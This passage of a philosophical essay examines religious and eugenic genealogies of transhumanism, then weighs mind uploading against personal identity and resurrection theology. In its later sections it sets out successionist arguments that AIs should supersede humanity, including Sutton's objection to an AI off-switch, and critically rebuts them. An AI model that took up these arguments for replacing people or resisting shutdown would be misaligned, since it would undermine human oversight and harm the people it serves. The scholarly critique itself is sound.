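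Neither story, however, has the Christian plot, in which one great transformation, coming soon, makes everything different. Gilgamesh gives up his search, and the rest of the world does not change. In the Buddhist text, human lifespans shrink to ten years and then grow again, and the coming Buddha is one in a series, so his kingdom is not the final goal of history. A common wish can explain why people want to be uploaded, but these examples do not show that it leads them to expect such a transformation.

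Hughes treats borrowing and a common wish as compatible explanations. He thinks that Enlightenment thinkers transferred these widely shared desires from religious millennialism to science. If he is right, the desires reached science through Christianity but did not originate with it.

Independent reasoning explains other parts of the likeness to religion. I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, for example, needs no religious premise. In 1769 the French philosopher Denis Diderot, a materialist, speculated that brains might be taken apart and put back together later, and that machines might have minds. These ideas follow naturally from the belief that thinking is something matter does.

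Even the idea that history is accelerating has a source outside theology. The blog post *some history of singularity* (2011) credits the American historian Henry Adams with first picturing history as a curve approaching the vertical. In the 1900s Adams proposed a law of acceleration and divided history into mechanical, electrical and ethereal phases. He adapted the idea of phases from physics.

That leaves less for borrowing from religion to explain. The strongest remaining evidence of borrowing is the belief that the coming change will give all of history its purpose. Kurzweil's forecast about computing does not depend on that belief, so the belief is the sort of unnecessary detail that suggests copying.

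### Japanese robots as a test

Geraci writes that the belief in superintelligent machines and mind uploading is "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". If he is right, a country with advanced robotics and a different religious history should have different hopes for its machines, and Geraci thinks Japan does.

In Shinto, Japan's indigenous religion, sacred power can be present in manufactured objects as well as in trees and rocks. When Japanese factories first installed robots, Shinto priests often performed rituals for them and workers brought flowers. In 1928 Makoto Nishimura built a golden automaton to celebrate Emperor Hirohito's accession, and some people prayed to it. The roboticist Masahiro Mori has written that "robots have the Buddha-nature within them". According to Geraci, Japanese people welcome robots into this world as partners, while Moravec and Kurzweil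 want machines to take them out of it.

The contrast is some evidence for Geraci's claim. It also answers one of Thomas's objections to Noble, that Christian millennialism cannot explain Japanese inventiveness. Geraci can agree, because his theory is about what people hope machines will do for them, not how many they build. Thomas's other example, the Soviet space programme, is weaker because Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, read as a young man in the Moscow library where Fedorov worked. Historians disagree about how much Fedorov influenced him.

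The comparison has weaknesses as a test, however, because the United States and Japan differ in many ways besides religion, including their labour markets, industrial policies and how their comics portray robots. Geraci also compares American books about the distant future with Japanese attitudes to robots in factories and public life. A fairer test would compare American factory workers with Japanese ones, or Kurzweil with Japanese futurists.

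The religious influence in Japan is also hard to measure. Geraci cites the scholar Ian Reader, whose Japanese acquaintances regularly told him that Japanese religion no longer exists. Reader thinks they absorb religious ideas without recognizing them. He may be right, but if people's denials don't count against the theory, some other evidence must be able to. Geraci warns against reading too much into Mori's remark, since Buddha-nature is in everything and Mori says we cannot be sure a robot will ever be conscious. Some Japanese communities hold similar rituals for printing blocks.

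Finally, the two cultures have not developed separately. Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, has been predicting the singularity for years. We can't tell from one example whether people without a Christian upbringing can find the idea attractive or whether he took it from American writers. A better test would cover many countries and measure how much Kurzweil each country's futurists had read.

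### Race and eugenics

Other scholars think the emphasis on Christianity overlooks racism. Ali's account centres on race, although it also begins with religion. He argues that Europeans first defined themselves as Christians against Muslims, especially during the Crusades, and later as European, white and Western. At each stage they treated people like themselves as the model of a human being. He uses the term "White Crisis" for periods when non-white people challenge white dominance and white people respond with predictions of doom. On this view, the fear that AI will destroy the world is partly a fear of losing a world that white people control.

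Ali's best historical link is Christopher Columbus, who held views like Joachim's and saw himself as a messianic figure who would help to free Jerusalem from Muslim rule. His case documents a connection between apocalyptic belief and European conquest. The connection between Columbus and modern AI is much looser, because it depends on the claim that later movements descended from Joachim inherited his hostility to Muslims along with his three ages. Over eight centuries, people could have kept the three ages and dropped the hostility. Ali's theory would gain support if predictions of AI catastrophe became more common among white writers when racial hierarchies came under challenge, rather than simply following advances in AI.

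In a 2024 paper, Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres argue that transhumanism, Extropianism, Singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism descend from eugenics, and they group these movements under the acronym TESCREAL. Cosmism takes its name from the Russian tradition that Fedorov began, and the rationalists are the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky. Effective altruists try to do the most good they can with their money and time, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements also share members, funders and a vision of utopia, and that they drive the race to build human-level AI.

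Transhumanism's link to eugenics is better documented than almost any of its links to Christianity. Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name, was president of Britain's Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Hughes replies that almost all transhumanists today support reproductive freedom and regard selective breeding as a foolish distraction from gene therapy. He adds that Haldane, whom they consider a closer ancestor, rejected the eugenicists' authoritarianism. This is a good reply to the charge that transhumanists want forced sterilization, but it does not show that their ideas have a different origin, because people can inherit a goal and reject the methods once used to pursue it.

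The genealogy is weaker for AI successionism. Eugenicists wanted better human children, while someone who wants machines to replace humanity has given up on human heredity. Both views may rank lives by intelligence, but philosophers ranked beings this way long before Francis Galton. Suzanne van Geuns's objection, that the connection with eugenics is too widespread to show much, also applies here.

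### Several ancestors at once

The movement could have inherited from both Christian millennialism and eugenics, so these genealogies conflict only if each is presented as the sole origin. The Oneida community had already combined millennialism with the breeding of better people before Galton named eugenics.

Even if these hopes have several ancestors, some of the proposed ancestors may not be real, and the real ones may not have contributed equally. A useful genealogy has to explain a specific feature of the modern view. Showing that the view has Christianity somewhere in its past is not enough, because most ideas that developed in Europe do. Johannes Kepler, for example, had religious reasons for studying the planets, and astronomers still learn his laws of planetary motion.

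Nietzsche, an atheist, is one of the best-documented sources of the belief that humanity should give way to something greater. Max More's 1994 essay *On Becoming Posthuman*, which Zimmerman discusses, quotes Nietzsche's *Thus Spoke Zarathustra*, whose prophet teaches that mankind is something to be overcome. More wrote that "Humanity is a temporary stage along the evolutionary pathway" and called for an end to gods and faith. Nietzsche was the son of a Lutheran minister, so one could try to trace the belief further back to the Church. But More wanted people to become posthuman themselves, which is a different hope from wanting machines to replace them.

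## Mind uploading compared with the soul and the resurrection

The hope of being uploaded resembles the religious hope of life after death, and some critics accuse people who want to be uploaded of believing in a soul without admitting it.

### Scan, model and run

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes the method that many people expect to become feasible first.

1. **Scan.** Technicians freeze a brain, take it apart layer by layer, and record where the neurons are and how they connect.
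2. **Model.** They load the record into a computer program that simulates how each neuron behaves.
3. **Run.** They start the program and connect it to artificial eyes, ears and limbs, or to a virtual body in a virtual world.

This method destroys the original brain. The model's connections must keep changing as it runs. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, who wrote a technical plan for emulating brains, warned that a model with fixed connections would probably be a "severely confused mind", unable to form lasting memories.

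Even a perfect emulation would save the original person only if it *was* that person. Moravec and Kurzweil think it would be, because they hold the pattern view of identity, on which a person is a pattern of information and anything with the same pattern is the same person, whatever its material. According to Villegas's theological dissertation *The desire to upload* (2023), Kurzweil reaches this view by elimination. He argues that our bodies constantly replace their cells, so what makes us the same people over the years cannot be our matter and must be the pattern, which lasts.

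Kurzweil's argument shows that nobody needs any particular atoms to survive. It does not show that a person could survive having the whole brain destroyed and a new one built from a record, because ordinary replacement is slow and each new cell joins a body that is already alive.

### The charge that uploaders believe in souls

Villegas finds a tension in what transhumanists believe. They deny that people have an essence beyond the physical, which is why they think technology can recreate a person. Yet they also claim that the recreated person is the same one, which suggests "some sort of intangible essence". We can state the charge as an argument:

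1. Uploading saves a person only if the person can leave the body.
2. Only a soul can leave a body.
3. So anyone who expects uploading to save people believes in souls.

Functionalists reject the second premise. They think a mind depends on how its parts affect one another, not on what the parts are made of. Such a pattern needs matter, but no particular piece of matter. Two chess players can write down a position, destroy the board and finish the game with another set. The game always needed a board or a written record, but nothing immaterial passed from one set to the other. Most believers, by contrast, think a soul can exist without any matter.

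Chalmers also argues that the upload would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If consciousness disappeared during the process, it would either vanish suddenly when a single tiny part was replaced, which he finds extremely unlikely, or fade gradually. If it faded, the person might see only in black and white but still describe colours and believe that nothing had changed. Chalmers thinks it much more plausible that consciousness would remain throughout.

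The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that neurons do. Someone who thinks only living tissue can be conscious might also accept the strange result that experience would fade as chips replaced neurons. The chips would produce the same descriptions of colour whether or not any experience remained, so the descriptions are not evidence of experience.

Chalmers is a dualist because he thinks facts about consciousness go beyond the physical facts. But his dualism concerns the properties of physical systems, not a separate thing that could travel from one system to another. He thinks any system with the right organization would have the same conscious states, so he can expect uploads to be conscious without believing in souls.

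The functionalist reply defeats the argument as stated, but it does not establish the pattern view. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches you molecule for molecule, with the same organization and the same kinds of experience. But if someone killed you and spared the twin, you would be dead, so two beings can share a pattern without being the same person.

### Two copies at once

Suppose that technicians scan the brain of a man called Dave without harming it, then run a computer model of it. Chalmers calls the man BioDave and the running program DigiDave. Both remember Dave's childhood and think they own his house. Most people would say that BioDave is Dave and that DigiDave is a copy. If so, it is hard to see how destroying the brain could have turned DigiDave into Dave, since DigiDave would have been exactly the same either way.

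One answer is the closest-continuer theory, on which Dave survives as whichever later being is most closely related to him. That being is BioDave if he exists, and otherwise DigiDave. But suppose the scan destroys the brain and the technicians run the same file on two identical computers, producing A and B. The next day, only A has a headache.

- If A and B are both Dave, then A is B. That cannot be right, because only one of them has a headache.
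- If only one of them is Dave, nothing in the pattern determines which, since both began with the same one.
- If neither is Dave, he would have survived as A if the technicians had left the second computer off. His life depended on a machine that had no effect on A.

Chalmers thinks the best reply for an optimist about uploading comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who argued that identity is not what matters in survival. On this view, Dave can survive as both A and B without being identical to either. This is consistent, but it means that the person who enters the scanner cannot expect to be the one person who wakes up afterwards. Chalmers acknowledges that there would also be awkward questions about who has a right to Dave's possessions.

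The duplication problem is also evidence against the charge that uploaders believe in souls. Technicians cannot copy a soul as believers have usually understood it, so a believer can say that Dave is whichever of A and B has his soul, even if nobody can tell which. A defender of the pattern view cannot say this, which is why duplication is a problem for that view. The charge does fit an uploader who feels sure of waking up as exactly one of the two.

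A 2009 survey of 931 philosophers, which Chalmers cites, is further evidence against the charge. It asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds a duplicate from new matter. 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31 per cent the view that the person dies. Philosophers who based identity on psychology favoured survival by 67 per cent to 22. Those who thought identity depends on a further fact beyond bodily and psychological continuity, as a soul would be, favoured death by 47 per cent to 33. Among the philosophers surveyed, the view closest to belief in a soul therefore went with less optimism about surviving as a duplicate.

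Some transhumanists have made the opposite accusation, that their critics' arguments depend on religion. In a 1997 mailing-list exchange preserved in Geoff Smith's message *Re: Does a copy know?*, John K. Clark argued that a copy could not discover that he was a copy without "religious mumbo jumbo". His claim is too strong, since DigiDave could learn from the laboratory's records that he began as a file. But he could not learn from them whether that history makes him someone other than Dave.

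### Replacing a brain slowly

Chalmers also gives a more hopeful case, in which surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. No single operation seems enough to kill him. If Dave remains the same person through each operation, then the wholly artificial person after 100 months is Dave.

The surgeons could work faster, finishing in hours, then minutes, then seconds. It is hard to say at what speed Dave would stop surviving, so perhaps he would also survive if they replaced his whole brain at once. Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate stages matter. A ship arguably remains the same ship if its owners replace one plank at a time, whereas a duplicate built from scratch is a new ship.

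The arguments from duplication and from gradual replacement cannot both be sound, and Chalmers is unsure which is wrong. He would happily undergo gradual uploading but would hesitate if the procedure destroyed his brain and started a copy. His caution seems right, because in the gradual case there is one continuous stream of consciousness, whereas a stored file can start any number of streams.

The first premise of the charge about souls also doesn't apply to gradual replacement. Dave's brain becomes artificial while he goes on thinking, so he never leaves it for another place. Someone who defends uploading with this case alone doesn't have to assume that anything can leave a body.

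### What Christians expect to rise

The charge also misdescribes the usual Christian hope, which is that God will raise the body. Paul wrote to the Corinthians, "It is sown a physical body, it is raised a spiritual body." In the Greek, which Pamment examines in *Raised a Spiritual Body*, the word translated "physical" is *psychikon*, from *psyche*, which often means "soul". Paul is therefore contrasting two kinds of body, not a body and a departed soul.

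Popular preachers have kept this emphasis on the body. Hal Lindsey, the evangelical writer whom Cole-Turner compares with Kurzweil, assured readers that they would not wander about heaven as "disembodied spirits" and that anyone dissatisfied with their present body would get a glorious new one. Thomas Aquinas thought that the soul survives death, but that saving the soul alone would not save the person. *Reincarnation, closest continuers and the three card trick* quotes the philosopher Peter Geach's summary of Aquinas's position as "my soul is not I".

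Many Christians believe in an intermediate state between death and the resurrection, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses John W. Cooper's argument that this belief commits them to dualism about body and soul. But Turner (2017) points out that dualists must then explain why God would raise the body that died. The reason is clear if people simply are their bodies, since they could not live again unless their bodies did.

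Christians were also puzzling over the body's changing matter long before Kurzweil. According to *The doctrine of the resurrection of the same body*, early modern writers knew that the parts of a living body constantly change. They worried even more about cannibals, because God could not return the same flesh to both the eater and the eaten. Merricks, in *The Resurrection of the Body*, describes the theory behind this worry, on which God reassembles the tiny parts that composed a body at death. The pattern view avoids this problem, since two people can use the same atoms at different times, but it allows two copies to claim to be the same person.

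### Hick's replicas

In 1976, the philosopher of religion John Hick proposed a theory of resurrection that is much closer to uploading. *The Identity of Animals and People* (Broadview Press, 2011) sets out the three cases he used to persuade readers. In the first, someone disappears here, and at the same instant a person with exactly the same body and memories appears in Australia. Hick expects us to agree that this is the same person. In the second, the person here dies instead of disappearing, and the replica still appears in Australia. In the third, the replica appears in another world whose inhabitants have all risen from the dead.

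*The Revision Theory of Resurrection* (Steinhart 2008) describes a resurrection in which no soul is transferred. God knows the arrangement of every atom in a dying body and arranges new atoms in the same way elsewhere. The replica is dying too, so God heals it at once and may make it younger. These stages match those of uploading fairly well, with God's knowledge corresponding to the scan and the new matter to the computer.

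Hick's theory therefore has the same problem with duplicates. If God can make one replica, God can make two, and the arguments about A and B apply to them unchanged. Hick can reply that God would never make a second replica, and we could rely on God for this more than on a technician. But even if there is only one replica, we still need a reason to think it is the person who died. The philosophers Antony Flew and Terence Penelhum pressed Hick on this, and Dilley tries to improve on Hick's answer in *Resurrection and the ‘replica objection’*. Flew also thought it would be unjust to reward or punish a replica for what someone else had done.

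Steinhart's solution is to give up identity between the dead person and the resurrected one. He calls the soul the body's form, related to the body as a program is to a computer. He thinks God can make an improved counterpart that depends on this program and on the dead person's life. The counterpart is not the person who died ("Sorry, you're dead", he tells the reader), but he argues that we should still care whether our counterparts exist. Uploaders who accept Parfit's reply would have to take much the same view of their uploads.

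Two scientists who became priests offer the closest theological match to mind uploading. According to Counterbalance, a science-and-religion website, the biochemist Arthur Peacocke held that if we rise with any sort of body, it is because God has kept our most distinctive pattern. The physicist John Polkinghorne wrote of "information bearing patterns" that God remembers and will re-embody. Hick likened Polkinghorne's idea to his own replica theory in a 2009 article, reprinted as *Extract John Hick on Resurrection* (2016). These theologians wrote in the computer age, so the resemblance may exist partly because theology borrowed the language of information, rather than because uploaders borrowed from theology.

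By 2009 Hick had come to doubt such theories. The pattern of a woman who dies of cancer in her eighties is that of a dying woman, so God would have to cure her and perhaps make her younger, which Hick found implausible. Uploading raises a similar problem. Moravec thought that human minds grow rigid with age and would need reprogramming to suit an endless life, but every such change makes the survivor less like the person who wanted to survive. Villegas finds this tension between staying oneself and becoming better in both Christian and transhumanist hopes, and thinks they differ mainly over whether God or the recreated person does the perfecting. In *Homo Novus* (2021), the theologian Dürr calls the transhumanist version "self-redemption".

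Uploading works much more like Hick's replica theory than like a soul's escape. But its attitude to the body is less like that of Christian resurrection, since a computer is a poor match for the "purified bodies" in Geraci's comparison.

### Kurzweil's father

Chalmers uses the term "reconstructive uploading" for rebuilding people from the records they left behind. Kurzweil hopes to do this for his dead father. According to Villegas, Kurzweil plans to feed his father's letters, papers and other belongings into a machine-learning system that would produce an artificial personality. He would consider the replica a success if it passed a Turing test as his father, meaning that people who knew the man could not tell the difference.

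The grief that motivates mind uploading is not unique to transhumanists. Muhammad Ahmad, who does not call himself a transhumanist, programmed a chatbot with his late father's typical responses so that his children could talk to it. He could want this without believing that the chatbot was his father, so the same grief can accompany different beliefs about identity.

Kurzweil's wish to bring back his father also depends less on the pattern view than his wish to live forever does. A convincing replica could give him company and conversation even if his father remained dead. But if Kurzweil's own upload turned out to be somebody else, he would have gained nothing for himself.

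A strong wish can lead people to accept weaker proof, and Kurzweil's test is easy to pass. His father's letters contain only what he chose to write down, and the people judging the replica would know only what he had shown them. A replica could satisfy them all without having any of his private memories. Even on the pattern view, such a replica would lack much of the pattern. Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might recover much more from brain scans and long video recordings, but even a perfect reconstruction would face the problem of A and B.

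Wanting to survive does not always make people credulous. The transhumanist Alexey Turchin keeps detailed daily logs and wears a headset that records his brain activity, to help some future system rebuild him. Yet he ranks this plan below both stopping ageing and cryonics, because he worries that the result might not be him. Experiments on death anxiety may show how far such wishes affect people's attitudes to uploading in general, but not whether A or B would be Dave. Christians who hope to see their parents again have the same motive as Kurzweil, so if the motive alone refuted the pattern view, it would refute the resurrection too. The motive is still a reason to ask for better evidence than a family's impression that the replica is right.

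## The case for AI successors and whether it is an eschatology

Unlike people who hope to survive by uploading their minds, AI successionists argue that the future could be good even if no human being, themselves included, survives to see it. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism*, a critical essay from the blog No Set Gauge, credits the researcher Andrew Critch with naming this view. The essay distinguishes two outcomes a successionist might welcome. In the first, people go on living but lose control of the future to AIs. In the second, people and animals disappear, leaving AIs as the only beings with experiences. Someone can accept a mild version of AI control without wanting anyone to disappear. The essay grants, for example, that AIs that could not take bribes might make better government possible.

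### From Moravec to the Worthy Successor symposium

Hans Moravec, who told humans to "bow out", gave an early version of the view. In a passage that Torres quotes in Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, he said that "this is the end", because our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" after four billion years of competition. In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis used the name Cosmists for people who want to build godlike machines even at the risk of human extinction. He called their opponents Terrans and expected the two sides to fight a war that would kill billions. His Cosmists have little in common with the earlier Cosmist Nikolai Fedorov, who wanted science to raise everyone's ancestors from the dead.

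We know Google co-founder Larry Page's view mainly from other people's recollections. In a book cited by Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the physicist Max Tegmark recalled Page arguing at Elon Musk's birthday party in 2015 that digital life was "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution. When Musk disagreed, Page reportedly accused him of "speciesism", an unjustified preference for one's own species.

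Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, has publicly defended succession at greater length. He has said that AIs might "displace us from existence" and that we should prepare for succession instead of resisting it.

The physicist Guillaume Verdon founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, in 2022, writing as Based Beff Jezos. Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) quotes him telling rival AI builders, "We're building the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us." In the comments on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a reader quotes the movement's manifesto as declaring "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". Being indifferent to biology does not mean wanting humans to die out, and commenters there disagree about whether Verdon wants that. Many who use the label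 may not have thought about the question. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Where is this all heading* suggests that most of them just mean optimism about AI as a tool.

Dan Faggella, an AI market researcher, says the moral aim of advanced AI should be a "worthy successor", a being so capable and morally valuable that we would gladly let it decide the future of life in our place. About 100 people met in a San Francisco mansion to discuss this idea, according to a Wired report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. Sigal Samuel attended a second, invitation-only symposium for Vox, which Faggella held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. When Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience there that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing, Faggella replied that this was probably the only room in the country where most people disagreed with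 Carson.

Samuel reports that staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI were there, along with people from think tanks that shape American AI policy. She concludes that the view is becoming highly influential. Attendance is weak evidence of agreement, since Carson attended too. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier says he often hears the view from colleagues. He told an interviewer that few people hold it but that they "happen to be positioned in stations of great influence". He described young AI scientists at a lunch in Palo Alto who thought it unethical to have human babies, because parents become committed to their child instead of to the AI of the future.

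### Wanting, accepting and expecting

In Truthdig's *The Endgame of Edgelord Eschatology*, Torres distinguishes the descriptive claim that digital beings will replace us from the normative claim that they should. Many people near the AI laboratories make only the first. The engineer who told Teslo that permanent rule by an AI was not his preferred outcome added that he feared a worse one, that everybody might die. He was ranking bad outcomes, so calling him a successionist in Faggella's sense would be misleading.

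Eliezer Yudkowsky has said he would sacrifice humanity if that were the only way, and a reliable way, to get superintelligences that cared about one another and had fun. He was describing only a case in which humanity and these better beings could not both exist. He also said that we do not face this choice now, and he opposes building such machines in the near future. Torres nevertheless infers that Yudkowsky would have no problem pressing a button that replaced humanity with something better.

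Sutton's position is harder to classify. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports that he called the outcome an "unalloyed good", though he expected it to take several decades. He was more guarded in *Richard Sutton*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. There he acknowledged that succession could turn out well or badly, and said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. If he is serious about that condition, he would have to oppose a handover that most people rejected.

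### The argument from value

The argument that Faggella relies on most can be put in four steps.

1. Experience and flourishing make a world good, and it does not matter which species has them.
2. AIs could have far more of both than people can.
3. A world that AIs had taken over would therefore contain more good than one that people kept.
4. So it would be better for AIs to take over.

Faggella told the New York symposium that humanity carries the flame of consciousness like a torch, and that someone else might carry it further. He thought it silly to tie our moral hopes forever to "23 chromosomes". The idea behind this is respectable, since most people now think that an animal's pain matters even though it is not human, and a successionist can ask why only living tissue should count.

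One objection is that AIs may have no experiences at all. *Should The Future Be Human?*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that human consciousness seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them. The post also raises the question of whether many copies of one model would form a society of individuals or a single hive mind. Finally, it gives a reason to doubt that successors would share all our interests. A machine built only to make paperclips would still study physics to build better factories, but it might have no use for music.

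Successionists can answer by making consciousness a condition. The astronomer Martin Rees does so in *Martin Rees: If they're conscious we should step aside*, an episode of Faggella's podcast The Trajectory. Rees thinks the real tragedy would be to miss the chance of a far more diverse future, not to lose our species. With this condition, successionists can't act on their argument until there is a reliable way to find out whether a machine is conscious, and nobody has one yet. If we handed over the world to machines that we wrongly believed were conscious, nothing of value would remain to correct the mistake.

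The No Set Gauge essay objects to replacing humans even if the AIs are conscious and happy, because we cannot specify what we value well enough to let someone swap it for a larger amount. In its example, a man enjoying a forest meets a "forest successionist". When asked what he likes about real plants, the man says that they grow, smell nice, rustle in the wind and have bugs living in them. The successionist offers plastic plants with more of every property he named and calls his attachment to real ones backward, and the man loses the argument only because his list was incomplete.

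One reader of the essay replied that plastic was an unfair choice, and imagined a better forest with trees the size of redwoods, natural handholds for climbing, peaches and walnuts, glowing mushrooms to light the paths, and no ticks. Most of us would be delighted if such a forest existed, so refusing every improvement is hard to defend. But this reader would not replace all the forests on earth, because variety is valuable too, and that concession weakens the successionist's case. If happy AIs would be a good addition to the universe, we have a reason to create them alongside people, not to get rid of people.

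To argue that AIs should replace humans rather than exist alongside them, a successionist has to say that humans would be in the way. Torres rejects that conclusion but thinks posthumans would replace us, because they would see us as using up resources they could put to better use. Faggella's premises make that outcome good only if total value is all that matters. On such a theory, it would also be right to kill a contented person painlessly whenever two happier people could take that person's place. Most people regard this as a reason to reject the theory, because they think we owe something to existing people that we do not owe to beings we might create.

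### The argument from cosmic direction

Page and Verdon appeal to the universe as well as to what AIs would experience.

1. The universe tends to produce greater and greater intelligence.
2. AIs that surpass us are the next step.
3. We ought to help the universe go where it is tending.
4. So we ought to build such AIs and let them supersede us.

Sutton told Patel that the universe has gone through stages. Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. He called living things "replicators", since parents, for example, can make an intelligent child without understanding how intelligence works. Designers who did understand it could change it deliberately and much faster, and their AIs would design further AIs. Sutton thinks we should be proud to begin this age of design. By his own criterion of understanding, however, the age may not have begun, since Patel described today's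 AIs as entities we do not fully understand.

John Smart, another guest on The Trajectory, argues that intelligence passes through fixed stages, from chemistry to biology, then nervous systems, then digital minds. Verdon argues from physics that matter has a bias towards arrangements that are good at capturing and using energy, and that intelligent civilizations are the best at this. A civilization that builds superhuman AI can capture still more energy, so he expects the same bias to favour it.

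We can judge these trends from only one planet, and most of its organisms are still microbes. The main objection, though, is that even if the trends are real, they don't give anyone a duty to assist them. The stars will burn out too, and we don't think we should make that happen sooner. Sutton invites us to step back from being human and "take the point of view of the universe", but the universe has no point of view. The judgement that more intelligence is better is Sutton's own, and he would need another argument for it, perhaps the argument from value.

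Accelerationists have a more practical reply. As the Foundation for American Innovation summarizes it, a civilization that tries to freeze its technology will collapse, so it must "expand or die". That may be a good reason to keep inventing things, but it is an odd reason to accept replacement, because a civilization that avoids collapse by giving way to another species has not saved its people.

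### The argument from inevitability

Sutton gave Patel his argument in four parts.

1. No government or organization controls the whole world, and people do not agree on how to run it.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.
5. So succession to AIs, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable.

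The conclusion leaves open whether the successors will be machines or altered human beings, and it contains no recommendation. But in the abstract for his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton treats AI as the universe's inevitable next step and urges us to welcome it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

Patel accepted all four premises but still objected to the attitude. He said that someone in Russia in the early 1900s might have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and that change was coming, but should have asked what kind of change before supporting it. Sutton had said he is open to change because he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", but Patel's example shows why that is not enough reason to support a particular change. The Industrial Revolution and the Bolshevik Revolution were both changes, and people could affect how each turned out. Even if a change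 is inevitable, it may not be good, just as the inevitability of death is no reason to die early.

Some of the premises are also less secure than Patel allowed. Even without a world government, countries agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. An agreement on AI would be harder to reach because breaking it would bring much greater rewards. Vernor Vinge thought for this reason that no ban would hold, but the difficulty does not make an agreement impossible. Torres quotes Nick Bostrom's claim that we will eventually obtain every important technological capability as an example of Silicon Valley fatalism, but Bostrom made that claim on the condition that development efforts do not effectively cease.

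Intelligence also does not reliably bring power. Physicists designed the atomic bomb, but politicians decided when to use it. The premise that intelligence brings power is more plausible if the gap in ability is as large as the one between people and chimpanzees. Sutton observed that most people have no say over nuclear weapons or even their own governments, and concluded that we should avoid feeling entitled and concentrate on our own lives. But someone with little control over nuclear weapons could just as reasonably want more control.

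### The argument from descent

Moravec's "mind children" are the best-known example of the fourth argument, and Sam Altman uses similar language, though he is not a successionist. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) quotes his suggestion that we will be "the first species ever to design our own descendants".

1. Good parents want their children to become independent and in time to take their place.
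2. AIs would be our children.
3. So we should want AIs to become independent and take our place.

Sutton compares AIs to children when he argues against people who want a way to switch AIs off. In an interview excerpted in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, he asked whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. When asked whether he would be at peace with AIs wiping out humanity, he answered, "I don't think there's anything sacred about human DNA".

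His remark about DNA is stronger than it may seem. A reader of the No Set Gauge essay wrote that humans living 10,000 years from now would be no more "us" than AIs would, since neither would share our present values. Anyone who cares about distant descendants mainly because of their genes should explain why genes matter so much, since adoptive parents care about their children without that genetic tie.

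Still, adoptive parents raise the child. Patel pointed out to Sutton that the Nazis were human too, and that we would hesitate to hand power to the next generation if we expected it to be Nazi. He said that parents do not plan their children's careers but do try to teach them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, and that we could try to do the same with AIs. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach, but parents teach values without waiting for everyone to agree on them. The comparison with children therefore supports training AIs carefully before giving them any power, which is roughly what people who work on AI alignment want. Parents may also restrain a violent child, so the comparison does not support letting AIs kill us.

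Sutton himself also weakened the claim of kinship when he told Patel that we can choose to celebrate AIs as our offspring or to be horrified because they are not us. If that is a choice, then kinship can't oblige us to step aside, because we could escape the obligation by choosing differently.

### Torres and the unsaved believer

In *Endgame*, Torres argues that belief in digital successors is an eschatology, borrowing the phrase "atheistic eschatology" from the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff. Torres compares its adherents to the "Armageddon Lobby", American Christians whose expectation of the end times affects US policy in the Middle East. According to Torres, nearly everyone in Silicon Valley accepts a "descriptive eschatology", the belief that the future will inevitably be digital, and successionists add that we should help bring that future about.

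Much of the resemblance to religion that Torres describes does not apply to successionists such as Faggella. The essay mentions immortality through cryonics, uploaded minds and humans who become gods. Altman may hope for these things, but Faggella promises nothing like them to people who accept his argument. Someone who expects to be dead or powerless when the new world arrives does not fit the apocalyptic pattern that Geraci describes. In a later essay, Torres distinguishes successionists from people like Altman, which leaves less evidence that successionism is a religion of salvation.

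The idea of a descriptive eschatology is also too broad. Torres predicts that posthumans, if anyone creates them, would soon let biological humans die out, but nobody would call Torres a believer in a secular religion for forecasting the end of our species. An eschatology needs more than a prediction that something will end, and Thomas Moynihan's work makes it clearer what else it needs.

### Apocalypse or extinction

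Moynihan distinguishes apocalypse, which completes the moral order by making the universe what it ought to be, from extinction, which ends that order. After extinction, the beings who cared about right and wrong are gone, and the physical universe continues with no tendency of its own to bring about what they valued.

If AI successors are conscious and kind, moral order survives the loss of the human species and may improve. If they are unconscious, succession is simply extinction, followed by machines that keep running. The two outcomes might look the same to an outside observer. A successionist who is confident of the good one is therefore making a large claim about the inner life and character of machines that do not exist yet. The four arguments differ in how much they rely on such confidence.

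The argument from cosmic direction relies on it most. Moynihan's idea of extinction assumes that the universe is indifferent to what we value. Verdon denies this, and he has described e/acc as having faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence. Torres's label suits this argument well, but not completely, because Sutton's history of the universe has no final stage in which everything is as it should be. In its latest stage, AIs go on designing other AIs.

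The argument from value does not imply that the better future is guaranteed, and Rees thinks we could squander it. Someone who reasons this way compares possible worlds much as a government compares policies, though on a vastly larger scale. The argument becomes more like apocalyptic thinking when Faggella calls the creation of a successor the great "and ultimately, only" moral aim of advanced AI, because the purpose of everything before that event is then to bring it about.

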